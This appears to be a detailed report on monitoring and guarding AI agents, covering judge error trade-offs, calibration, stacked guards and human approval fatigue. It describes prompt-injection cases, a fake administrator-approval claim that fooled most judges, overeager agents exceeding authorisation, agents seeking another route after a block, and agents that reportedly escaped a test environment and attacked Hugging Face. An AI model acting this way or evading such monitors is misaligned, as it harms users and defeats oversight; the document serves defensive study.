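The baseline can become outdated when the provider updates the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers can change a model's weights, safety policies and supporting systems while customers keep sending requests to the same address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that measured such changes. In one, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In another, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long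 conversations had reversed. These studies measured what models write, so they are only indirect evidence of how much an agent's pattern of actions might change.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that a monitor with an outdated baseline may raise false alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. It proposes suspending the agent as soon as the model changes, discarding the old baseline, building a new one from a validation run, and reinstating the agent only if it passes. The proposal is for a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, but the same steps would work for a baseline of tool calls or payments.

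The customer first has to know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may no longer be the one in use. The customer can check for changes itself by giving the agent the same harmless tasks every week and comparing the records. It should expect some variation even without an update. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a question to the same model version produced a different answer for 2.8% of questions with one version and 7.0% with another.

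Logs may also arrive too late or omit the relevant fact. *Control 1.8*, a third-party guide to securing Copilot Studio, describes the export of agent activity to Microsoft's audit system as near real-time, but says the full inventory of an organisation's agents can take longer to appear. A new agent could therefore be working before the security team knows it exists.

Wang and colleagues caution that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence, and that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. One vendor might mark a transfer "complete" when the bank accepts the request, and another only when the money arrives. An organisation can work out what an entry means, and find missing entries, by comparing the vendor's log with the bank's record.

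### Responses that need no access to the agent

If the organisation issued the agent's credentials, it can revoke them without the vendor's help. In Entra, an administrator can disable an agent, which prevents it from signing in to Entra and any connected application. Microsoft recommends combining its risk detections with Conditional Access, a service that decides whether to grant access to a resource. A policy can then block high-risk agents automatically. Because the detections are offline, the block applies only to later access attempts.

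When an administrator marks an alert as safe, the monitoring service learns not to flag similar activity, so a mistaken decision could hide a later attack. Microsoft keeps detections for up to 90 days, so an organisation that may need them for a longer investigation has to export them.

Revoking one credential does not revoke the others an agent can use. Disabling the assistant in Entra would have no effect on a bank password stored by the vendor, so the company would also have to change the password or ask the bank to close that login. It should also check whether revocation ends sessions that are already open. If the assistant and an employee share an account, revoking access stops both, and the log may not distinguish their actions.

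The organisation can also block an action at the target system. A bank account can have a daily limit for each recipient and a list of approved payees, and a company's mail server can hold messages that contain a customer list. These controls stop a payment or message before it goes out, without anyone inspecting the agent, and they apply whether the agent used a named tool, a script or a browser.

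An organisation can enforce limits at the system an agent acts on only if it owns that system or the system offers suitable settings. Even then, a bank that enforces a payment cap cannot tell whether the user requested the payment. The bank also has no record of whether the agent read a confidential file beforehand, so a rule against paying after such a read would require the bank and the system holding the file to share information. If a vendor's agent sends data only to the vendor's own servers, the organisation may have no system where it can block the transfer, and can only limit which data the agent may read.

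Separate credentials make these limits easier to set. With its own bank login, the assistant could have a daily cap of 500 per recipient while the finance director keeps a higher one. If the assistant uses the director's login, the bank has to apply the same limit to both.

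## Should a guard block an action or report it afterwards?

When a guard can check an action before it happens, the organisation must choose whether the guard should block a suspicious action or let it run and report it to someone who can respond. Blocking is the easy choice for a rule that software can check exactly, such as the assistant's daily cap, because a correct counter never stops a permitted payment. The choice is harder when a judge decides, because a judge will usually miss some violations and stop some legitimate work.

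### Reasons to block and reasons to wait

The main reason to block an action is that some effects are permanent. Nobody can recall a customer list once a stranger has read it, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment after the thief has moved the money. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives a rubric for choosing which requirements a guard should enforce while the agent runs. The strongest candidates are those where the harm is hard to undo, software can check the relevant facts in advance, and the rule is precise. Later review suits cases where people can correct a mistake or where the decision needs social or ethical judgement.

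Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A guard can hold any purchase above 5,000 euros until a person approves it, because the amount is known and the limit is clear. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for such a check, so Koch leaves it to audits, human review and the design of the ranking. The rubric is a design proposal that Koch has not yet tested on working agents.

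The main reason to report an action afterwards is that wrongly blocking it interrupts legitimate work. The block may delay a payment past its due date or disrupt a whole task, as when LeanGuard blocked a patient's registration, which made most of the later calls fail.

More evidence is also available after an action than before it. Before a payment, the guard has the request and perhaps the conversation so far. A day later, an investigator may also have the supplier's answer to a query, the rest of the session and any further payments to the same account. Some detectors, including Zavrak's, need the complete session.

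### An illustrative cost rule

A simple calculation can weigh these reasons against each other. It is an illustration, not an established standard. For a single call, let

- $p$ be the chance that the call is a violation,
- $L$ be the loss if a violation goes ahead,
- $r$ be the share of that loss that a later response would recover, and
- $c$ be the cost of blocking a permitted call.

If the guard allows the call, the expected loss is $p(1-r)L$. If it blocks the call, the expected cost is $(1-p)c$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

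$$p(1-r)L > (1-p)c$$

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $50,000, a wrong block costs $20 in staff time, and 1 call in 1,000 is a violation.

| Share of the loss recovered ($r$) | Expected loss if allowed | Expected cost if blocked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.00 dollars | 19.98 dollars | Allow and report |
| 0 | 50.00 dollars | 19.98 dollars | Block |

The call is equally suspicious in both rows, and only the chance of getting the money back differs. With these figures, the choice changes when $r$ is about 0.6. The rule also gives the level of suspicion that justifies a block. When a response would recover 90% of the loss, blocking is the better choice if $p$ is above about 0.4%. The threshold falls to about 0.04% when nothing is recoverable.

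The value of $r$ has to include the chance that anyone notices the violation. If a monitor detects 60% of violations and the response recovers 90% of the loss from those, $r$ is only 0.54. At that value, allowing the call costs 23 dollars on average, so blocking becomes cheaper.

The rule leaves out the cost of investigating alerts, which can be large if most are false. It measures all harm as an average sum of money, although a leaked medical record harms someone outside the organisation, and a small firm might not survive a single loss of 50,000 dollars. It also treats each call separately, but an attacker can try again after a block. The inputs are estimates, and if $p$ were 0.005 instead of 0.001, blocking would be cheaper in both rows.

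The rule also leaves out the options between blocking and allowing, such as asking a person or delaying the action. If the assistant's payments wait in a queue until the evening, an alert at noon still leaves time to cancel one before any money moves. The delay makes reporting reasonable for a payment that would otherwise be irreversible.

### How long detection can take

The later a response starts, the less it usually recovers. Discovery can take a long time even at a leading AI developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an internal security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

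The table takes the date of the attack from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, and the events of 16 to 20 July from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. The dates of Hugging Face's later statements come from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and those of the final reports come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

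| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents, without knowing whose they are | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies a related attack and starts revoking credentials | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 |
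| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical reconstruction | 16 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish full reports | 46 |

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own systems, without access to the agents. OpenAI, which ran the agents, took longer to connect them to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

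For the cost rule, the most important delay is the time until someone contains the harm. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The same account suggests that the agents had free access to the open internet for days before someone intervened. An agent can do a lot in that time, so an organisation shouldn't assume a high $r$ just because it has a monitor.

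The incident also supports the argument that evidence improves with time. Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials. The reconstruction of 27 July added findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the duration of the attack. Anyone deciding on a response on 16 July had only the less accurate account.

OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim comes from the company whose agents were responsible, and it covers only detection, not what the agents would have done after a block.

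### The frontier between misses and false blocks

The cost rule requires a value of $p$ for each call, which a judge can help estimate. For example, a judge could rate the risk of each outgoing email as high, medium or low.

| Judge's rating | Share of violating emails | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

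If the guard blocks only emails rated high, it misses 40% of violations and stops 5% of permitted emails. If it also blocks those rated medium, it misses 10% of violations and stops 20% of permitted emails. It would have to block every email to miss no violations. It could instead block the high emails and a random half of the medium ones, in which case it would miss 25% of violations and stop 12.5% of permitted emails.

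Each of these results has the lowest possible false-block rate for its miss rate. Ray applies a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to guards that make a single decision from fixed information. The best rule starts with the ratings with the highest ratio in the last column and works down until it reaches the miss rate the organisation can accept.

No rule based on these ratings can miss only 10% of violations while stopping only 5% of permitted emails, because it would have to separate violating from permitted emails that are all rated medium. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Adding software around the judge cannot improve this trade-off either if it only reprocesses the same ratings.

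The cost rule then determines which point on the frontier to use. If 1 email in 1,000 is a violation, a high rating raises $p$ to about 1.2%, a medium rating raises it to 0.2%, and a low rating lowers it to about 0.01%. With the earlier costs, the guard should block only high-rated emails if a response would recover 90% of the loss. If nothing is recoverable, it should block medium-rated emails too.

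New information can improve the frontier itself, but only if the judge can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The call and the instruction behind it were identical within each pair, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other from an untrusted tool's output. A judge that receives only the call has to give both versions the same score, which amounts to 50% when ties count as half. When the judge also received the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, on the same counting. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with half a billion parameters.

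A better guard can also judge the same text more accurately. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to assess individual tool calls, includes a manual review of the guard's 575 errors on fixed test sets. Of these, 307 were false alarms, most of them overcautious. In 79 of the 307, the agent had met suspicious content but handled it safely. The guard might have avoided these 79 errors without new data, because the text it assessed included the agent's safe response.

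### Rare violations and long tasks

When violations are rare, a guard with low error rates can still block mostly permitted calls. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 10 are violations, and the guard misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted calls. On average, it will block 9.5 violations and about 1,000 permitted calls, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocks will be correct.

Such a guard may still be worth using, depending on the costs of wrong blocks and violations as well as the share of blocks that are correct. At 20 dollars each, the wrong blocks cost about 20,000 dollars, while the correct ones prevent losses of 475,000 dollars if each violation would have cost 50,000 dollars and nothing was recoverable. If a wrong block cost 500 dollars instead, the guard would cost slightly more than it saved.

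With the same numbers, a guard that reports instead of blocking raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 real ones. Each alert takes time to investigate, and staff who find nothing wrong in a hundred alerts may give the next one little attention.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that have gone rogue, makes the same calculation with measured error rates. An LLM judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. A guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but raised false alarms on 78% of the others, so only about 9% of its alerts were correct.

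*StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic share of rogue runs, but that would be very high for an ordinary business agent. If 1 run in 10,000 were rogue, about 1 in 590 of the same LLM judge's alerts would be correct. Guards that check formal rules can have high false-alarm rates too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

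Misses add up over a long attack. If each of $H$ steps is a violation and the guard misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H$$

A guard with a 5% miss rate per step has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 violating steps. To reduce that chance to 5%, the guard would need a miss rate of about 0.26% per step. If each of the 20 steps has only a 1 in 10 chance of being a violation, a guard with a 5% miss rate has about a 9.5% chance of missing at least one violation.

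The formula assumes that misses are independent. They can occur together if a judge has one blind spot and the attacker uses it at every step. If misses always occurred together, the guard would either miss all 20 steps or catch them all, and the chance of at least one miss would stay at 5%.

False blocks add up in the same way. With a 1% false-block rate and independent errors, a legitimate task of 50 calls has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong block. An agent that takes many small steps therefore needs a more accurate judge than one that does the same work in five calls.

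### Setting a threshold for 23 judges

An organisation has to set the judge's threshold from examples, and Ray tested how well this works with 23 judges. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace tasks with prompt-injection attacks. Each judge scored 97 ordinary user tasks, which counted as permitted, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The judges saw only the written instructions, not the tool calls or the events before them, so their task was simpler than a live guard's.

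The judges' AUROC scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing. Larger models did not consistently do better.

Ray set the thresholds with conformal calibration, a method that limits the average miss rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. It takes $n$ examples of violations and a target miss rate $\tau$, and calculates

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score among the violations. If $k$ is 0, the method has too few examples to support any threshold, and the guard blocks everything.

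At a target of 5%, the guard blocked everything with all 23 judges. Ray used half of the examples to set each threshold and the other half to test it, which left about 17 violations for calibration. Since 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down, $k$ was 0. The guarantee held only because a guard that blocks everything cannot miss a violation. There were too few examples, so even an excellent judge would have had the same problem.

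At a target of 10%, $k$ is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half. A single violation that looks harmless can pull the threshold down to the scores of ordinary tasks. With Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the guard missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted tasks. At a target of 20%, the guard missed 13.8% of violations, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

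A target of 5% for one decision needs at least 19 examples of violations. To apply the same limit to a whole task of 20 steps, Ray's basic method divides the target by 20, which raises the minimum to 399. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but the recorded tasks must then resemble those the agent will carry out.

An attacker can also undermine the calibration, which assumes that future violations will resemble the examples. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text of each violation without changing the judges' thresholds. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. It fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Such text would not affect the daily cap, because the cap uses only the recipient, the amount and the date.

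### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray also ran a working agent with and without a gate. The agent was a small Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and each task exposed it to a prompt injection. The gate scored every proposed tool call and blocked those that scored at or above its threshold. Both conditions used the same 949 combinations of task and attack.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
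|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by refusing 78% of calls. A gate that refused as many calls at random would probably also stop many attacks, because an attack that needs several calls fails when one of them is refused. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that the judge could recognise an attack. The fall from 45 to 30 with the more lenient gate could be due to chance. The two gates had different thresholds as well as different judges, so the comparison does not show which model is the better judge.

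The drawback of blocking was clearest in the 560 runs that involved office work such as email and calendars. No attack succeeded in those runs even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Gemma 2 9B scored well on fixed examples, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it was not very useful as a gate on banking tasks. At its strictest setting, it blocked 35% of calls, and task success fell from 41% to 33%. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could be chance. All these figures come from a weak agent that failed most tasks even without a gate, so they are a poor guide to the rates for a current commercial agent.

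An organisation can run its judge over old logs to find out which calls it would have blocked, but it still needs such experiments to find out what the agent would have done next. Suppose two assistants would both pay a forged invoice. If the payment is blocked, one tells the user and stops, while the other looks for a different way to send the money. Old logs don't reveal this difference, because both assistants leave the same log when the payment goes through.

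Ray proves the general point with two simple systems that behave identically without a guard and whose actions get the same scores from the judge. After a block, one system ends safely but the other may propose a new violation, so preventing every violation requires more blocking in the second. No method that uses only the unguarded logs and the judge's scores can distinguish them. In Ray's smaller rerun, 5 attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate in place, which shows that blocking can change the outcome for a real agent too.

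Because an agent reacts to being blocked, it can help for a guard to keep a record of its own decisions. Ray worked through a two-step example in which a blocked agent makes one more proposal. The judge always gives the second proposal the same score, but that proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked first proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. A guard that stores the first score can keep unsafe runs to 5% while blocking an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. For the same limit, a guard that uses only the current score and step has to block 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold 1.14.

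Only some evaluations of guards account for these reactions. *StepGuard* runs the same agent on the same tasks with each guard in turn, so its results include whatever the agent does after a block. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses replay to estimate how different guards would treat the same proposals. Replay makes the guards' decisions easier to compare, but it leaves out any new proposals the agent would have made in response to a block.

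### A judge that blocks, and its dry run

Google sells a guard of this kind, called semantic governance policies, which was still in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes rules in plain English, and a language model decides whether each proposed tool call complies with them. The steps below follow Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*.

1. The agent's model returns a response that proposes a tool call.
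2. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the response and sends the call, the conversation and the relevant rules to the judge.
3. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response continues to the agent. If it fails either one, Google's software replaces the call with a denial message, so the harness never receives it.

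Because the gateway sits between the agent and its model, the judge has the user's request, which a gateway in front of a tool server normally lacks. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. A rule allows the agent to send unreleased results only to company addresses, so the judge permits an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. A planning document also contains a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user had not asked for it.

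Some of Google's other examples do not need a judge. One rule forbids automatic refunds above 75 dollars, and a short program could enforce it without error if the call includes the amount. Using a language model instead adds a chance of mistakes, and the only benefit is convenience. Google advises customers to keep access controls, rate limits and network security in place. The judge is more useful for the first check, because whether a call matches the user's request depends on the meaning of both.

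In the sample set-up in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks the action, if the judge is unavailable. The developer also has to turn off streaming, in which the model sends its output piece by piece, because the judge does not support it.

Google offers a dry run in which the judge records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, recommends reviewing these verdicts before turning on enforcement, because they come from a language model and may vary. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* likewise advises customers to check a report of the calls the guard would have blocked. If the judge misreads a rule, the administrator can reword it and try again. Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends writing rules in complete sentences, with exact limits and wording that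 matches the tool descriptions.

A dry run is good for finding false blocks, since the organisation can review every call the judge would have denied. It is much less useful for finding misses. If only 10 calls in 100,000 are violations, a random sample of 1,000 allowed calls will probably contain none. The organisation can learn more by adding its own test violations, such as a planted instruction to email a dummy customer list, and counting how many the judge would deny.

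Like old logs, a dry run also can't show how the agent responds to a denial, because no call is denied. Once enforcement is on, the agent receives the judge's reason for refusing a call, which can change its next step. *StepGuard*, by contrast, withholds the guard's reasoning from the agent. An organisation can measure the effect on its own agent by running the same test tasks and planted attacks on dummy accounts, with enforcement off and then on, and comparing how many tasks and attacks succeed.

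## Do several guards together protect better than one?

An organisation whose judge misses too many violations can add a second guard. The pair may let fewer violations through, but how many fewer depends on how often both guards miss the same ones and on which guard's decision is final when they disagree.

### Two ways to combine guards

Guards can work in sequence on the same action. The harness holds a proposed call while a fast filter checks it, and a slower judge then examines the call if the filter flagged it. The designer decides how to combine the verdicts.

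Guards can also be placed at different enforcement points. For example, the harness might check the assistant's `send_email` calls, while the company's mail server holds any outgoing message that contains a customer list. The mail server can also stop an email that a script sends without calling the tool, although some actions may still bypass both. Each guard normally decides without the other's verdict, so either can block the message.

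### One email through four checks

Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell a new supplier when to expect payment. A planted line in the supplier's message makes the assistant add three customers' names and home addresses to the reply. The supplier is not on the approved list. The table shows what happens to the `send_email` call as it passes through an illustrative sequence of guards.

| Check | Question | Outcome for this email | Time added |
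|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Is the assistant's access still valid, and is the recipient approved? | Access is valid but the recipient is not approved, so the text needs a check | 0.05 s |
| Classifier | Does the text look like personal data? | Flags the addresses | 0.02–0.09 s |
| Judge | Is it personal data, and did the user ask to send it? | Finds customer details that the request does not explain, and asks a person | 0.9–1.5 s |
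| Person | Should this email go out? | Refuses | Minutes or hours |

The time for the rule is the median Uchibeke measured for the Passport. The next two times come from *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source set of guards from Meta. Its small classifier, PromptGuard 2, takes 19 or 92 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, depending on the version. Its judge, AlignmentCheck, took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds on two steps of a published example. PromptGuard looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, not for personal data, so its speed is only a rough guide to how long a model of that size needs.

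The three automatic checks take 0.9 to 1.6 seconds in total. An email to the same supplier containing only a payment date would pass the classifier and go out after at most 0.15 seconds. If the user had revoked the assistant's access, the rule would block the email at once, and no later check should be able to override it.

The judge never examines an email that the classifier passes, which saves time but means the judge cannot catch the classifier's misses. If the organisation sent those emails to the judge as well, it would catch some of the misses, but every email to an unapproved recipient would then wait for the judge.

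### What the separate error rates imply

Suppose the classifier and the judge each miss 10% of violations, both check every action, and either can block it. A violation then gets through only if both miss it. The pair still misses 10% if both miss the same violations, and none if each catches everything the other misses. It misses 10% of 10%, or 1%, only if their errors are independent.

For any two miss rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the joint miss rate lies between these limits:

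$$\max(0,\ \beta_1+\beta_2-1)\ \leq\ \beta_{\text{both}}\ \leq\ \min(\beta_1,\beta_2)$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two guards' misses, then

$$\beta_{\text{both}} = \beta_1\beta_2 + \rho\sqrt{\beta_1(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_2(1-\beta_2)}$$

If two guards each have a 10% miss rate, the probability that both miss is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, the correlation between their errors. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the 1% for independent errors.

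Adding a guard can increase false blocks. If two guards each wrongly stop 2% of permitted actions, together they wrongly stop 2% if they block the same actions and 4% if they never block the same one.

The organisation can also require both guards to flag an action before the harness blocks it. The same rule applies when the guards run in sequence and the judge can clear actions the classifier flagged. Compared with blocking an action when either guard flags it, this rule blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more harmful ones through.

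| How the verdicts combine | Miss rate | Miss rate if independent | False-block rate | False-block rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either guard may block | 0–10% | 1% | 2–4% | 3.96% |
| Both must flag the action | 10–20% | 19% | 0–2% | 0.04% |

To find out where in these ranges the pair will fall, the organisation has to run both guards on the same violations and count those that both miss. It cannot work this out from separate test results for each guard.

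### LlamaFirewall: either guard may block

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck separately and together on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. PromptGuard read the user's messages and the tool results, while AlignmentCheck compared the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. In the combined test, a flag from either guard counted.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
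|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Of the attacks that succeeded without a guard, PromptGuard missed 43% and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their errors had been independent, 7% of the attacks would have got past both guards, but 10% did. Their misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, even though the two guards read different parts of the record.

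The benefit of adding a second guard depends on which one the organisation already runs. Adding the PromptGuard classifier to the AlignmentCheck judge cut successful attacks by a further 1.1 percentage points, a small improvement, and lowered task success by only 0.4 points. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard cut successful attacks by 5.8 points and lowered task success by 4.3 points.

These figures probably overstate how well the guards protect. The team counted an attack as stopped if a guard flagged the run at any point, even after the harmful action. All the attacks used one style of injection, and the agents in the recordings could not react to a block.

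### Auto mode: a second stage that can clear

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same input again, reasoning step by step, and can clear the flag.

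Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Stages in use | Permitted actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

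The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false flags, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had rightly flagged. It receives only flagged actions, so it cannot catch actions that the filter missed. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a code repository's history.

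The trade may well be worthwhile for a coding agent. In a session of 1,000 permitted calls, the filter alone would stop about 85, and the full sequence would stop about 4. For a rule against emailing customer data, where nobody can undo a missed violation, the organisation might prefer to have a person review everything the filter flags.

An early check that allows actions outright has a larger effect than either stage. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review them later. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the violating actions overall, and 70.3% of those that the classifier evaluated.

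Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. But the agents often edited a file instead when the expected command was unavailable. An organisation that puts an "always allow" rule first in a sequence of guards should therefore check what an agent could do with the permitted actions alone.

### Why guards miss the same violations

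Ray's result on the best trade-off for a single decision also covers combinations of guards, so combining guards that receive the same input doesn't remove the limit on what one guard could achieve. Auto mode's reasoning stage could still improve on the filter, because a quick yes or no makes poor use of the text. A third or fourth reading of the same text would add less.

Missing context is harder to fix by adding judges. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guard that reads only the conversation and the command cannot tell the two apart. One such guard, TS-Guard, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins.

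Wu and colleagues' own guard, Caper, runs each command once in a sealed copy of the workspace, with no network access. It records the effects and gives a judge a summary of them. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The team ran the same judge with and without the summary.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
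| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects reduced harm even more than observing them did, but it didn't change the number of false blocks. The same team designed the guard and this benchmark, and none of the hidden tools tried to detect the sealed copy and behave well inside it. The method also can't approve an email or a payment, because nobody can take back a real one after a trial run. Approving those requires other evidence, such as a record of which message first mentioned the recipient's account.

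Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, including whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though the test included some of the attacks Anthropic had used to make the changes.

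Guards built on the same model may share its weaknesses, although these sources do not measure how often that happens. Using different models helps only if they fail in different cases, and a single trick, such as Ray's false claim of administrator approval, can weaken several of them at once.

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten ready-made detectors on prompt injections hidden in emails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables. PIGuard caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables. An agent that used both would have two working guards for emails but effectively only PIGuard for tables.

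Mozilla.ai also tested two general-purpose judges, GLIDER and FlowJudge, on 13,054 function calls. The judges had to decide whether each call named an existing tool, supplied enough arguments and suited the user's request. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of relevant cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLIDER scored 0.38. FlowJudge scored 0.09, or 0.5 when its instructions included three worked examples.

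Three runs of FlowJudge on the same calls gave almost identical scores but agreed only weakly on individual calls. For one correct call, its written explanations contradicted one another. Neither judge had been trained for this task, so the results are weak evidence about guards built for function calls. They do show the risk of adding a judge merely because it is available. If either guard can block a call, the stack inherits every false block that the weaker one makes. Two of the three questions, whether the tool exists and whether the required arguments are present, don't need a judge because a short program can answer them from the tool's schema.

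### A person as one of the guards

Many organisations would make a person the last guard in the sequence. But people who get a long series of approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

To find out what this approval is worth, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic then ran the auto-mode classifier on the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

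| | Person blocked | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, 110 would still have gone through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers added almost nothing, mainly because they missed so many commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

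Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers worked in an unfamiliar environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own projects might be more careful. People in the study also had to approve a stream of routine commands, so the results don't show how well someone would review the few cases that a judge escalates.

Asking users for approval less often may produce better results. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is consistent with people looking harder at a few larger decisions, although they may also just disagree with plans more often.

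But the fatigue can return when violations are rare. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is a violation, and a judge with auto mode's error rates sends a person every call it would otherwise block. That person would see about five calls in 1,000, and only about one in six of those would be a real violation. Each request should therefore include what the person needs to decide quickly. For the supplier email, that would be the recipient, the user's original instruction and the lines with the addresses.

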